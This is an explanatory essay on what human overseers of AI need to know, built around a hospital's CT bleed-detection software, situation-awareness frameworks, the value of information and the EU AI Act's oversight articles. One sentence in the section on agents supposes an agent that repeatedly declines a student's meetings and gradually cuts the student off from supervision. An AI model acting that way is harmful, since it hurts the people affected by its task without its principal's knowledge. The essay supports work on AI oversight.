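# Epistemic access in human oversight of AI: what an overseer needs to know, and how explanations can supply it

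## What does it mean for an overseer to have epistemic access?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for risky work often assign a person to watch the system and step in before it does harm. That person, the overseer, can help only if they know enough about the situation to tell when to step in and what to do. Oversight researchers call this condition epistemic access.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The software marks suspect regions, gives each scan a probability of a bleed and can move worrying scans up the queue. A reporting radiologist reads the same scan and signs the report. A senior radiologist audits the arrangement by reviewing past cases for errors that no single case would reveal, and she can restrict or suspend the software's use. A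 missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight must be deliberate and aim to reduce risk. Someone has to give the overseer the job, and oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Both radiologists are overseers under these definitions, though they need to know different things.

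### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions that a person must meet for their oversight to reduce risk. An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They have epistemic access if they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which includes knowing about the risk and about an action that would reduce it. They have self-control if they can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. They have fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly, reducing risks with due regard for everyone else's interests.

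Any one of these can fail on its own. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the software starts to miss small bleeds in the scanner's images. The senior radiologist ought to find out and stop the software's use with that scanner until the vendor fixes it.

She lacks causal power if she spots the pattern but can only report it to a committee that won't read her report. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because it looks like a way to intervene but changes nothing. She lacks epistemic access if her audit tool shows only the scans the software flagged. The missed bleeds are all in unflagged scans, so she sees none of them, though she would have suspended the software that afternoon if she had known about them. She lacks self-control if the head of department threatens her into leaving the software alone. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives threats as an example because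 it treats the threatened overseer's actions as steered by someone else. Exhaustion is a more common example but a less clear one, since an exhausted radiologist also stops taking in what is on the screen. She lacks fitting intentions if she sees the pattern and could act on it, but keeps quiet because she recommended buying the software.

In a talk at a 2025 seminar, Langer and Sterz themselves reduced the four conditions to three by merging causal power and self-control, and kept knowledge as a condition. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises the talk.

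### Knowledge, responsibility and blame

The knowledge condition comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves praise or blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and was aware of enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things she might need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John does not seem blameworthy, at least if his mistake was innocent. A senior radiologist who leaves the software running when she has no sign that it misses bleeds is in much the same position.

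Sterz and colleagues build on this tradition. On their account, an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk exactly when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. An overseer who could not have known about the missed bleeds is therefore not responsible for them. Their account equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Ignorance does not always excuse, however. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for his ignorance and that it does not fully excuse him. So it matters why the radiologist did not know. A radiologist who skipped the training on the new scanner has less of an excuse than one who relied in good faith on an audit tool that hid the misses.

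Philosophers also disagree about whether the relevant belief must be conscious at the time. Suppose the radiologist learned two years ago that a change of scanner can disrupt the software, but this does not occur to her today. Those who say the belief must be conscious would call her ignorant. Their opponents would not, and they can reasonably point out that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy still seems blameworthy. But a belief that never comes to mind does not help an overseer prevent harm. It therefore seems possible to know enough to deserve blame but too little to be effective, which is a small problem for the formula.

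People may also blame an overseer who had no real chance to prevent a failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several high-profile accidents with automated systems, and the press coverage of them, and found that responsibility can fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but what Elish calls a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

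Experiments on the CT case suggest that blame depends on more than the radiologist's own error. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. One case had several versions, and in all of them the radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

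Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants that varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 75 percent faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53 percent faulted one who had also read it beforehand, although both reached the same wrong conclusion. The participants were members of the public judging short written cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts. The AI's flag also gave the radiologist some information. Still, a hospital should not assume that outsiders will work out what an overseer could have known before they decide whom to fault.

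An overseer's own sense of responsibility can also depend on how many options they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Software greyed out unsafe actions and left each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. People with a single option made better decisions but felt less responsible for a crash. They also felt less knowledgeable, even though everyone watched the same kind of flight with the same readings. The researchers found no difference in felt responsibility among people with two, four or six options. One possible explanation is that people with nothing to decide see little point in working out what is going on, in which case taking away causal power can also reduce epistemic access.

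In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish blame from answerability. They argue that a person who delegates work to an AI system must be ready to explain and justify the arrangements she made, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is compatible with the position of Sterz and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, Baum and Langer. Someone who did not know may escape blame but still have to explain why they did not know. In the CT case, whoever chose the audit tool should have to explain this at least as much as the radiologist who used it.

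### How much knowledge is sufficient?

Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective "if and only if" they meet all four conditions. They argue that people can usually reduce a risk reliably only if a suitable action exists, they are able to perform it, they know about the risk and the action, and they want to act. This supports the claim that each condition is necessary, but it gives no reason to think that the four together are sufficient, which is simply part of the definition.

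In one possible counterexample, the senior radiologist and the hospital's clinical safety officer have the same evidence about the new scanner. Each can suspend the software, is alert and wants patients to be safe, but neither acts because each assumes the other is dealing with the problem. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers. Sterz and colleagues could reply that neither overseer had sufficient epistemic access, because neither knew that the other would do nothing. They could give the same reply if the radiologist saw the misses but wrongly judged that suspending the software would do more harm than good, because their account of epistemic access includes knowing which effects of an intervention are most desirable.

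So the claim avoids counterexamples only because "sufficient" is vague. Whenever oversight fails, someone can say afterwards that one of the conditions was not sufficiently met.

The paper anticipates this complaint and defends the vagueness as essential. It argues that different settings demand different amounts of knowledge and that effectiveness comes in degrees, so calling an overseer effective means that they are effective enough for their setting. This seems right for a general definition, because a single fixed standard would not suit every overseer. A worker who watches a factory robot may need to know little more than that the arm is about to hit someone and that the red button stops it, whereas the senior radiologist needs to understand patterns across thousands of scans.

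But the defence doesn't help a hospital decide whether auditing fifty scans a month is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave that question open, and a better definition would not settle it. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues summarise, the lawyers' working group concluded that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. Somebody has to decide how many missed bleeds are tolerable, and how much time radiologists should spend on avoiding them. The four conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for certifying in advance that it will work.

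### Where knowledge gets lost

Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three parts: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and they must interpret it correctly. They treat the ability to intervene and the feasibility of an intervention as separate from monitoring. A slightly finer division helps in tracing a failure of epistemic access. The information must exist, the display must show it, the overseer must notice it and understand it, and it must bear on the choice of action. "Display" here means everything the overseer sees of the system, including outputs, scores, explanations, logs and warnings.

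Sometimes the information an overseer needs does not exist. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans, each read by two radiologists and three programs. Only the 385 scans on which at least one of the five raised a possible bleed went to adjudication, which found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed and at least one program had caught. Any bleed that all five missed would be among the other 3,517 scans and would not appear in the results. An auditor who relies on disagreements between doctor and software would likewise miss the errors they share, and improving her display would not reveal them.

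Information can also exist without reaching the person who needs it. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a hospital workflow in which trainee doctors on the night shift wrote their preliminary reports without access to the AI tool's results. A senior radiologist incorporated the results into the final report the next morning.

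An overseer may overlook what the display shows, and false alarms make this more likely. The software in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* flagged 12.65 percent of the scans that contained no bleed, compared with 0.17 percent for the radiologists. A radiologist who sees that many false flags might naturally start skimming them. But the software also caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed (they caught all 45 that it missed), so she may then pass over a flag for a bleed that she would also miss on her own.

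An overseer can notice a flag without understanding what caused it. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* breaks down 101 false alarms by cause. The largest group, 35 of them, came from thickening of the dura, the membrane around the brain. Others came from dense tumours, calcium deposits, blood vessels and image artefacts. A radiologist who knows these weaknesses can judge how much weight to give a highlighted patch. The auditor has a similar problem when flags rise after the new scanner arrives, since the cause could be more bleeding or only more artefacts.

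Finally, the overseer may understand the information and do nothing differently. Of the 65 radiologists who answered the survey in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 said they trusted the software when it agreed with their own reading, and two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. The survey measured attitudes, and a doctor who distrusts a flag may still look again. If she does not, the flag has no effect in the cases where it could have changed the report. An overseer may also fail to act because she does not know which actions are available. The senior radiologist may realise that the new scanner is causing the trouble without knowing that she can switch the software off for that scanner alone.

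Small losses compound across the steps. If each of the five steps preserved nine-tenths of the relevant facts it received, only about 59 percent (0.9⁵) would reach the decision.

### Language models, agents and explanations

The CT software is easier to picture than a language model, because each scan yields one set of results. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text and answers requests by generating text. Many language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace may run to many pages, and users often see only a summary of it.

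An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as browsing the web or running code. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Some harms also become visible only across many steps, such as when the agent repeatedly declines meetings with a student and gradually cuts the student off from supervision.

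Designers of all these systems hope that explanations will give overseers some of the knowledge they lack. An explanation can show why the system gave its output or why the output is right. Suppose the CT software correctly reports a bleed, but because the image came from a scanner used mostly for accident victims. An explanation of how the software reached its answer would reveal this shortcut and make the result look doubtful. An arrow pointing to the bright rim of fresh blood would let the reporting radiologist confirm the result within seconds, but it wouldn't show the auditor that the software had relied on the scanner's identity.

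## What does an overseer need to know, and how is that worked out?

The reporting radiologist and the auditor would want different explanations because they make different decisions. Sterz and colleagues list what overseers may need to understand, in terms general enough for both: what the system is doing, what state it is in, what risks and benefits it brings, how they can influence it, what effects intervening would have, and which of those effects are most desirable.

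Some of these are harder to know than they sound. Gaube and colleagues mention that a technical failure can stop a scan from reaching the server that runs the software. An unflagged scan may therefore be one that the software passed as clear or one that it never analysed. A radiologist who cannot tell which does not know how much the missing flag should reassure her. Besides switching the software off, she can overrule it on one scan, look again at the region it highlighted, change the order in which she reads scans, ask for a second opinion or stop displaying the software's outputs.

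The last item on the list is normative, social or cultural knowledge, rather than knowledge about the software. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers sometimes need it to assess a risk correctly. Suppose the auditor finds that the software misses more bleeds in older patients. Their scans may be harder to read, or the vendor may have trained the software on too few of them. She could use better data to find out which. She would still have to judge how large a gap the hospital can accept, and whether to give up some accuracy for younger patients to close it.

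No overseer needs complete knowledge of everything on this list. It gives only general categories, and someone still has to work out which facts a particular overseer needs. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have methods for doing this.

### Situation awareness

The central idea in these methods is situation awareness. It first attracted attention in aviation, when automation was introduced in cockpits and pilots needed help keeping track of what the aircraft was doing.

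The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley and has three levels. At level 1 a person perceives the relevant things around them, at level 2 they comprehend what those things mean, and at level 3 they project what will happen in the near future. A medical student who notices a bright patch on a scan but can't interpret it has reached only level 1. A radiologist reaches level 2 when she recognises the patch as fresh blood pressing on the brain, and level 3 when she foresees that the patient will deteriorate unless a surgeon acts soon.

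The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, in various fields, where situation awareness predicted performance. The count includes only studies with that result, so we can't tell from it how often researchers looked for the link and didn't find it. Still, it would be surprising if people who understood their situation did no better than people who didn't.

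Someone with excellent situation awareness can still lack epistemic access, because situation awareness covers most but not all of the list from Sterz and colleagues. A senior radiologist may have reached all three levels without knowing that she can switch the software off for one scanner. Even if we stretched "projection" to include the effects of her own possible actions, she could reach all three levels without knowing which effects to prefer.

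### What a system should show

Two frameworks turn Endsley's levels into advice about displays. The first, from *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022), sorts explanations of an AI system by the level of awareness each one supports.

Level 1 explanations describe what the system did, including its inputs and outputs. For the CT software, these would be the images it analysed, the probability it gave and the region it marked. Level 2 explanations give the reasons for what it did. People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind, so a useful answer might explain why the software flagged one patch and ignored a similar one on the other side of the brain. Level 3 explanations cover what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it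 to give a different result. For example, an overseer might want to know whether the software would have flagged the same patient's scan if it had come from the old scanner.

Sanneman and Shah stress that a level 2 explanation may not be enough for prediction. An explanation of why the software flagged one scan applies only to that scan, and the software may treat the next one quite differently. This matters more to the auditor than to the reporting radiologist, because a decision to keep the software running depends on how it is expected to handle future scans.

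The second framework is older and comes from military robotics. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the agent's predictions, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

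Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects of a display. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also insist that transparency should not always raise trust. If the display shows that an agent is unreliable, the operator should trust the agent less.

A later review of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes several experiments. In one, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried supplies for their squad. When the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its state and reasons, participants understood and predicted its behaviour better. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. In two other experiments,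 participants reviewed an agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles and made the best decisions with the fullest display, which included uncertainty. The fuller display did not slow them down in the first experiment, but it did in the replication. So predictions seem well worth showing, at least in simulations like these, but the case for showing uncertainty is more mixed.

The frameworks differ in where a designer begins. Chen and colleagues begin with the agent, so a designer could fully describe its goals, reasoning and predictions and still omit a fact the overseer needs, such as that the patient takes blood thinners. Sanneman and Shah begin with what the person needs to know, but deliberately cover only information about the AI system. Neither framework has much on how to correct an error. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) cite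 four questions a user should be able to ask of a system: why it did one thing instead of another, when it fails or succeeds, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Designers can easily forget the last question if they think their job is to explain the machine.

### From goals to information

Goal-directed task analysis is Endsley's method for finding out what a person in a given job needs to know. It starts from what people are trying to achieve, whereas an ordinary task analysis records what they do. This helps when the existing display is poor. A radiologist whose software has never shown which scans it failed to analyse will not have a habit of checking, so a record of her habits would not reveal that she needs this information.

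The analyst first identifies the main goals of the job and breaks them into sub-goals. The analyst then lists the decisions the person has to make under each sub-goal, and the information each decision requires at each of the three levels of situation awareness.

Most of this comes from interviews with experts. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, an online discussion among specialists, Endsley describes drafting as much of the goal tree as she can, then using each new interview to restructure it and add decisions and requirements. Experts tend to dwell on different goals, so a draft helps her see what is missing.

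In the CT case, the method might start with the reporting radiologist's main goal, which is that patients with a bleed get treatment in time and patients without one are spared it. Her sub-goals include reaching the right finding on each scan, reading the urgent scans first and reporting the software's failures to someone who can fix them. Under the first sub-goal, whenever the software finds nothing, she must decide whether to sign the scan as clear or read it again.

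The senior radiologist's main goal is for the software to do more good than harm across the department. One sub-goal is to notice when its performance falls. After the new scanner arrives, she must decide whether to keep using the software for that scanner's images. The two decisions require very different information.

| Level | Reporting radiologist: sign the scan or read it again? | Senior radiologist: keep the software on for the new scanner? |
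|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Whether the software analysed the scan, what it found, how good the image is, the patient's symptoms and history | How many bleeds the software caught and missed on each scanner, and when the scanner or the software changed |
| Comprehend | Whether the software is reliable on images like this one, and whether "clear" fits the symptoms | Whether there are more misses than chance would produce, and whether the scanner or a change in patients explains them |
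| Project | What would happen to the patient if there were a bleed after all, and how long a second reading would delay other patients | How many more bleeds the software would miss if it stayed on, and how much longer urgent patients would wait without it |

The table is far from complete, but a designer can already use it to decide what to leave out. For example, the highlighted patch on today's scan is essential to the reporting radiologist but nearly useless for the senior radiologist's decision. A better display will not always be enough, however. To count missed bleeds, someone has to re-read scans that the software marked clear, so the designer would also need to request staff time.

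The method is limited by what the experts know about the job. A radiologist can describe the decisions she has faced, and perhaps some that she has worried about. But if a new kind of software fails in a way that nobody in the hospital has seen, interviewing the staff won't add that failure to the tree. This problem is likely to be more common in AI oversight than it was in aviation, because AI systems change quickly and an agent that works through many steps creates decisions that few overseers have faced before.

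### Three layers of oversight

The table's two columns belong to what Gaube and colleagues call different layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, ideally before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and leads to changes in the software, the staff's training or the way the department works. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

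In Gaube and colleagues' version of the CT case, the reporting radiologist monitors continuously while she works. She compares the software's flags and scores with the image, the patient's earlier scans and what she knows about its typical errors. Senior radiologists and safety teams meet weekly or monthly, and also after an incident or a software update. They look at rates of alerts, clusters of overrides, incident reports and even unusual processing times. Regulators and compliance officers work from audits, reports of adverse events and negligence claims. They need to know what use the software has approval for and whether the hospital has strayed outside it, and a local doctor's preference for the software carries no weight with them. (Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but the periodic audits in their own example seem more realistic.)

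An auditor cannot detect drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs, from any single case. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the software misses 10 percent of bleeds on the old scanner and 20 percent on the new one. Each missed bleed looks like the kind of error the software has always made. If the senior radiologist audits fifty scans a month from the new scanner, and one in ten shows a bleed, she will see about five bleeds. She should expect one miss, compared with half a miss at the old rate, and that difference is too small to show that performance has changed.

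Fifty scans a month are too few for her to catch a doubling of the miss rate quickly. After two months she will have seen about ten bleeds, and even if the software were working as well as ever, there would be about a one in four chance that it missed two or more of them. After ten months she will have seen about fifty bleeds, and the chance of ten or more misses by luck alone would be only about one in forty. That many misses would be good evidence that the software had got worse, but patients would have been at greater risk for most of a year.

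She also needs the miss rate broken down by the right categories, such as scanner. If the new scanner images only a tenth of the hospital's bleeds, the same doubling raises the overall miss rate from 10 to 11 percent, which looks like noise. Gaube and colleagues list aggregation that masks clinically important errors among the ways oversight technology can fail. Aggregation can also hide unfairness between groups of patients, which an auditor can uncover only if the hospital records each patient's group.

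The layers depend on one another for information. A reporting radiologist who overrules a false all-clear protects that patient, but if she does not record the error, the senior radiologist has one less piece of evidence that the software is failing. Gaube and colleagues' example of automated insulin delivery for diabetes shows the same dependence. The patient checks the pump's suggestions, often several times an hour, against how they feel, what they have eaten and how active they have been. The clinician reviews the data every three months, and the logs may not record exercise or illness. A run of low glucose readings might come from a badly tuned algorithm or from a new jogging habit that only the patient knows about.

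The National Academies also argue that a team is well informed only if each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require, so it is not enough for one member to know something that another needs. They recommend displays that fit each role, to avoid overload, but that also let people switch on a view of what their colleagues are seeing. In the hospital, the senior radiologist could then check whether the safety officer has already noticed the problem with the scanner.

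### Which information is worth having?

A task analysis can produce a very long list, since almost any fact might bear on some decision. Decision theory offers a way to shorten it, by treating information as valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change what she does. Its value is the improvement she can expect from being able to act on it.

Suppose 2 percent of the scans the software marks as clear contain a bleed. A missed bleed costs 100 units, a second reading costs 1 unit, and a second reading catches every miss. These figures are invented. If the radiologist never re-reads a clear scan, her expected cost is 0.02 × 100 = 2 per scan. If she re-reads all of them, it is 1 per scan. Without further information, she should re-read them all.

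Suppose a warning about scan quality appears on 10 percent of these scans. The miss rate is 15.5 percent with the warning and 0.5 percent without it, which still averages 2 percent. A second reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hidden bleed is above 1 percent, because at 1 percent the expected loss from a miss (0.01 × 100) equals the loss of 1 from a second reading. So she should re-read the scans with a warning and sign the rest. The second readings add a loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per scan, and the bleeds she still misses add 0.9 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.45. Her total is 0.55, compared with 1 without the warning, so the warning is worth 0.45 per scan.

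A warning can be informative and still have no value, because it doesn't change what the radiologist does. Another warning might also appear on 10 percent of scans, with a miss rate of 3 percent when it appears and about 1.9 percent when it does not. Both rates are above 1 percent, so the radiologist would re-read every scan, as she did before. A warning's value also depends on how bad a miss would be. If a missed bleed were more than 200 times as bad as having to do a second reading, even a 0.5 percent chance of one would justify re-reading the scan, and the original warning would lose its value.

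A radiologist who re-reads every scan misses no bleeds. With the warning, she misses 4.5 bleeds in every thousand clear scans and saves 900 second readings, or 200 for each missed bleed. Some hospitals would refuse that trade because they consider a missed bleed worse than 200 extra readings, and their calculation should include the higher value they place on it. That value is a judgment that can't be derived from the arithmetic, so "which effects are most desirable" belongs on the list of things an overseer needs to know.

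The calculation also assumes that reading the warning takes no effort. If noticing and interpreting it took 0.45 units of effort per scan, a little under half the effort of a second reading, the benefit would disappear. In practice, extra information can also worsen people's decisions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a software agent recommended changes of route. Some participants received only the recommendation, some also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some received both the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. The reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of route, but adding the age of the information eliminated the improvement.

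An ideal decision-maker could not have done worse with the extra detail, because she could have ignored it. The detail was relevant, since fog can clear in an hour, but the researchers suggest that participants found it ambiguous and hard to interpret. In a second experiment, where participants already had information about both routes, any benefit from the reasons seemed smaller than the harm to people prone to complacency. Whether an item should be displayed therefore depends on who will read it and what else they know, and designers need to test this because they cannot calculate it.

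The test is also limited because it considers one person's decision at a time. Recording an override can't help the radiologist decide about that scan, because she has already decided, but the senior radiologist may need the record to find a pattern. Two facts can also be useful only in combination. Knowing just the date of a software update or just the monthly number of misses might not change the auditor's decision, but knowing both could persuade her to suspend the new version.

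Unforeseen risks are harder to deal with, because working out the value of a warning requires listing the possible outcomes and giving each a probability, and nobody can do that for a failure they have not thought of. Before the new scanner arrived, the scanner's name would have failed the test because it would not have changed anyone's decision. If a designer had therefore removed it from the audit tool, the senior radiologist would not have had the clue she later needed.

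One precaution is to re-read a small random sample of clear scans every month, including those without a warning. On the figures above, each of those readings costs more than it is expected to save. But someone has to re-read such scans to estimate the 0.5 percent miss rate, and the estimate may no longer hold when the hospital next changes its equipment.

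## What does the law say an overseer must be able to understand?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets out what the overseer of a "high-risk" AI system must be able to understand. A system can count as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement or border control, or if it is in a product regulated by the older product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws cover medical devices, so the CT software would probably fall under Annex I.

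The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the CT case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The articles on oversight require these two organisations to equip the radiologists, but place no duties on the radiologists themselves.

### Knowledge and power in Article 14

The main provision, Article 14, requires in its fourth paragraph that overseers be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things (official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Three mainly concern knowledge, and two concern power to act.

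| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Mainly about | In the CT case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Knowledge | She knows that thickened dura causes false alarms, and can see that flags have risen since the new scanner arrived |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Knowledge | She knows that an all-clear may make her read less carefully |
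| (c) | Interpret its output correctly, with the tools available | Knowledge | She knows whether a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of a bleed |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power | She can report a bleed that the software missed |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | Power | She can switch it off without losing the scans in its queue |

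This is close to Sterz and colleagues' distinction between epistemic access and causal power, but Article 14(4) leaves out two items on their list: the effects of an intervention and which of those effects are most desirable. The senior radiologist could satisfy all five points without knowing that urgent patients would wait longer if she switched the software off.

Point (b) requires the vendor to enable the radiologist to stay aware that people over-rely on automation, but a radiologist can know this and still over-rely. Read narrowly, the point might require little more than a paragraph in the training material. A broader reading draws on the first paragraph of Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. If radiologists who have read the warning still sign off the software's misses, it is hard to call their oversight effective. The broader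 reading seems to me to fit the article's purpose better, but under it a provider can't be sure how many misses are acceptable.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by features such as their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law may lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers double verification disproportionate.

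### What the vendor must write down

Much of the knowledge has to come from the instructions for use, which Article 13 regulates. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any "known and foreseeable" circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe the maintenance the system needs and the oversight measures, including those that help people interpret the outputs. Where relevant, they must explain how to collect and read the system's logs.

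For the CT software, good instructions would list the scanners the vendor tested it on and the miss rate for each. The senior radiologist would then know, on the day the new scanner arrived, that the vendor hadn't tested the software with it. She could investigate at once instead of waiting for a problem to show up in her monthly audits.

Other items apply only in some cases. The vendor must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". It must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", so this item does not require every system to produce explanations. The instructions must still contain enough information for the deployer to interpret outputs and use them appropriately, but a vendor might meet that requirement with a well-documented score.

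The instructions also can't cover a failure that the vendor did not foresee. They go to the hospital, which may file them in the purchasing department, so the radiologist learns what is in them only if someone includes them in her training or puts the important parts on her screen.

### What the hospital must arrange

That task falls mostly to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not specify how much of each is necessary, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A hospital could reasonably conclude that a qualified radiologist needs either an hour's introduction to the software or a week with examples of its mistakes.

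Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system based on the instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the software presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This is the closest the Act comes to describing the senior radiologist's job, but the duty to report and suspend use begins only once the hospital has a reason for concern, so it depends on somebody looking for problems.

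The legal minimum for keeping logs can be shorter than an overseer needs. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. In the earlier example, the senior radiologist needed about ten months of audits to become confident that the miss rate had doubled. If the hospital deleted logs after six months, she could no longer check the first four months to see whether the trouble started with the scanner or with a software update. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose arguably obliges the hospital to keep the logs longer.

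### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The later date would apply to the CT software.

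Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a vendor has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy CT software in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular requirements for Annex I products where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

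Article 4 of the AI Act has imposed a general duty on "AI literacy" since February 2025, but the Omnibus softened it. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development. Because the duty only requires them to try, and covers staff in general, it does not replace training a particular overseer on a particular system.

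The European Parliament and Council say the delay is partly due to the late arrival of technical standards. Standards matter because the Act's wording is so general. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard for oversight is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the European text, has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, overload, help with interpreting outputs, and training material. It treats "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias" as separate subjects, which suggests that its drafters do not think awareness is enough. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

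The Omnibus also calls for Commission guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, but the amended provision sets no deadline for the guidelines. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14. A hospital that wants to prepare now can consult more than the articles themselves, but nothing that would settle a dispute.

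### Conditions on the screen and the person

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a more practical account in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues and describes what organisations would have to do to meet them. It states that it does not offer a legal interpretation, and it covers all kinds of automated decisions, whether or not they involve AI.

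Some of its recommendations concern the interface. The display should use clear language without oversimplifying, and avoid excessive information. The system should hand over control early enough for the person to think, and give confidence scores and a rationale for its decisions. Screen colours also matter, because they can incline an operator to accept a decision hastily.

Others concern the operator, who may need expertise in a field such as radiology or finance. Training should cover how the system works, what the operator can do about its outputs, and a sample of real failures with instructions on how to respond. Operators should also know which kind of error to watch for most. A bank may worry about blocking honest customers, while a clinic that screens for cancer worries more about missing a tumour. Where a decision has no objectively right answer, operators need criteria for a good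 one. This goes well beyond the text of Article 14 and restores part of what it leaves out, because an overseer who knows which errors are worse knows something about which effects to prefer.

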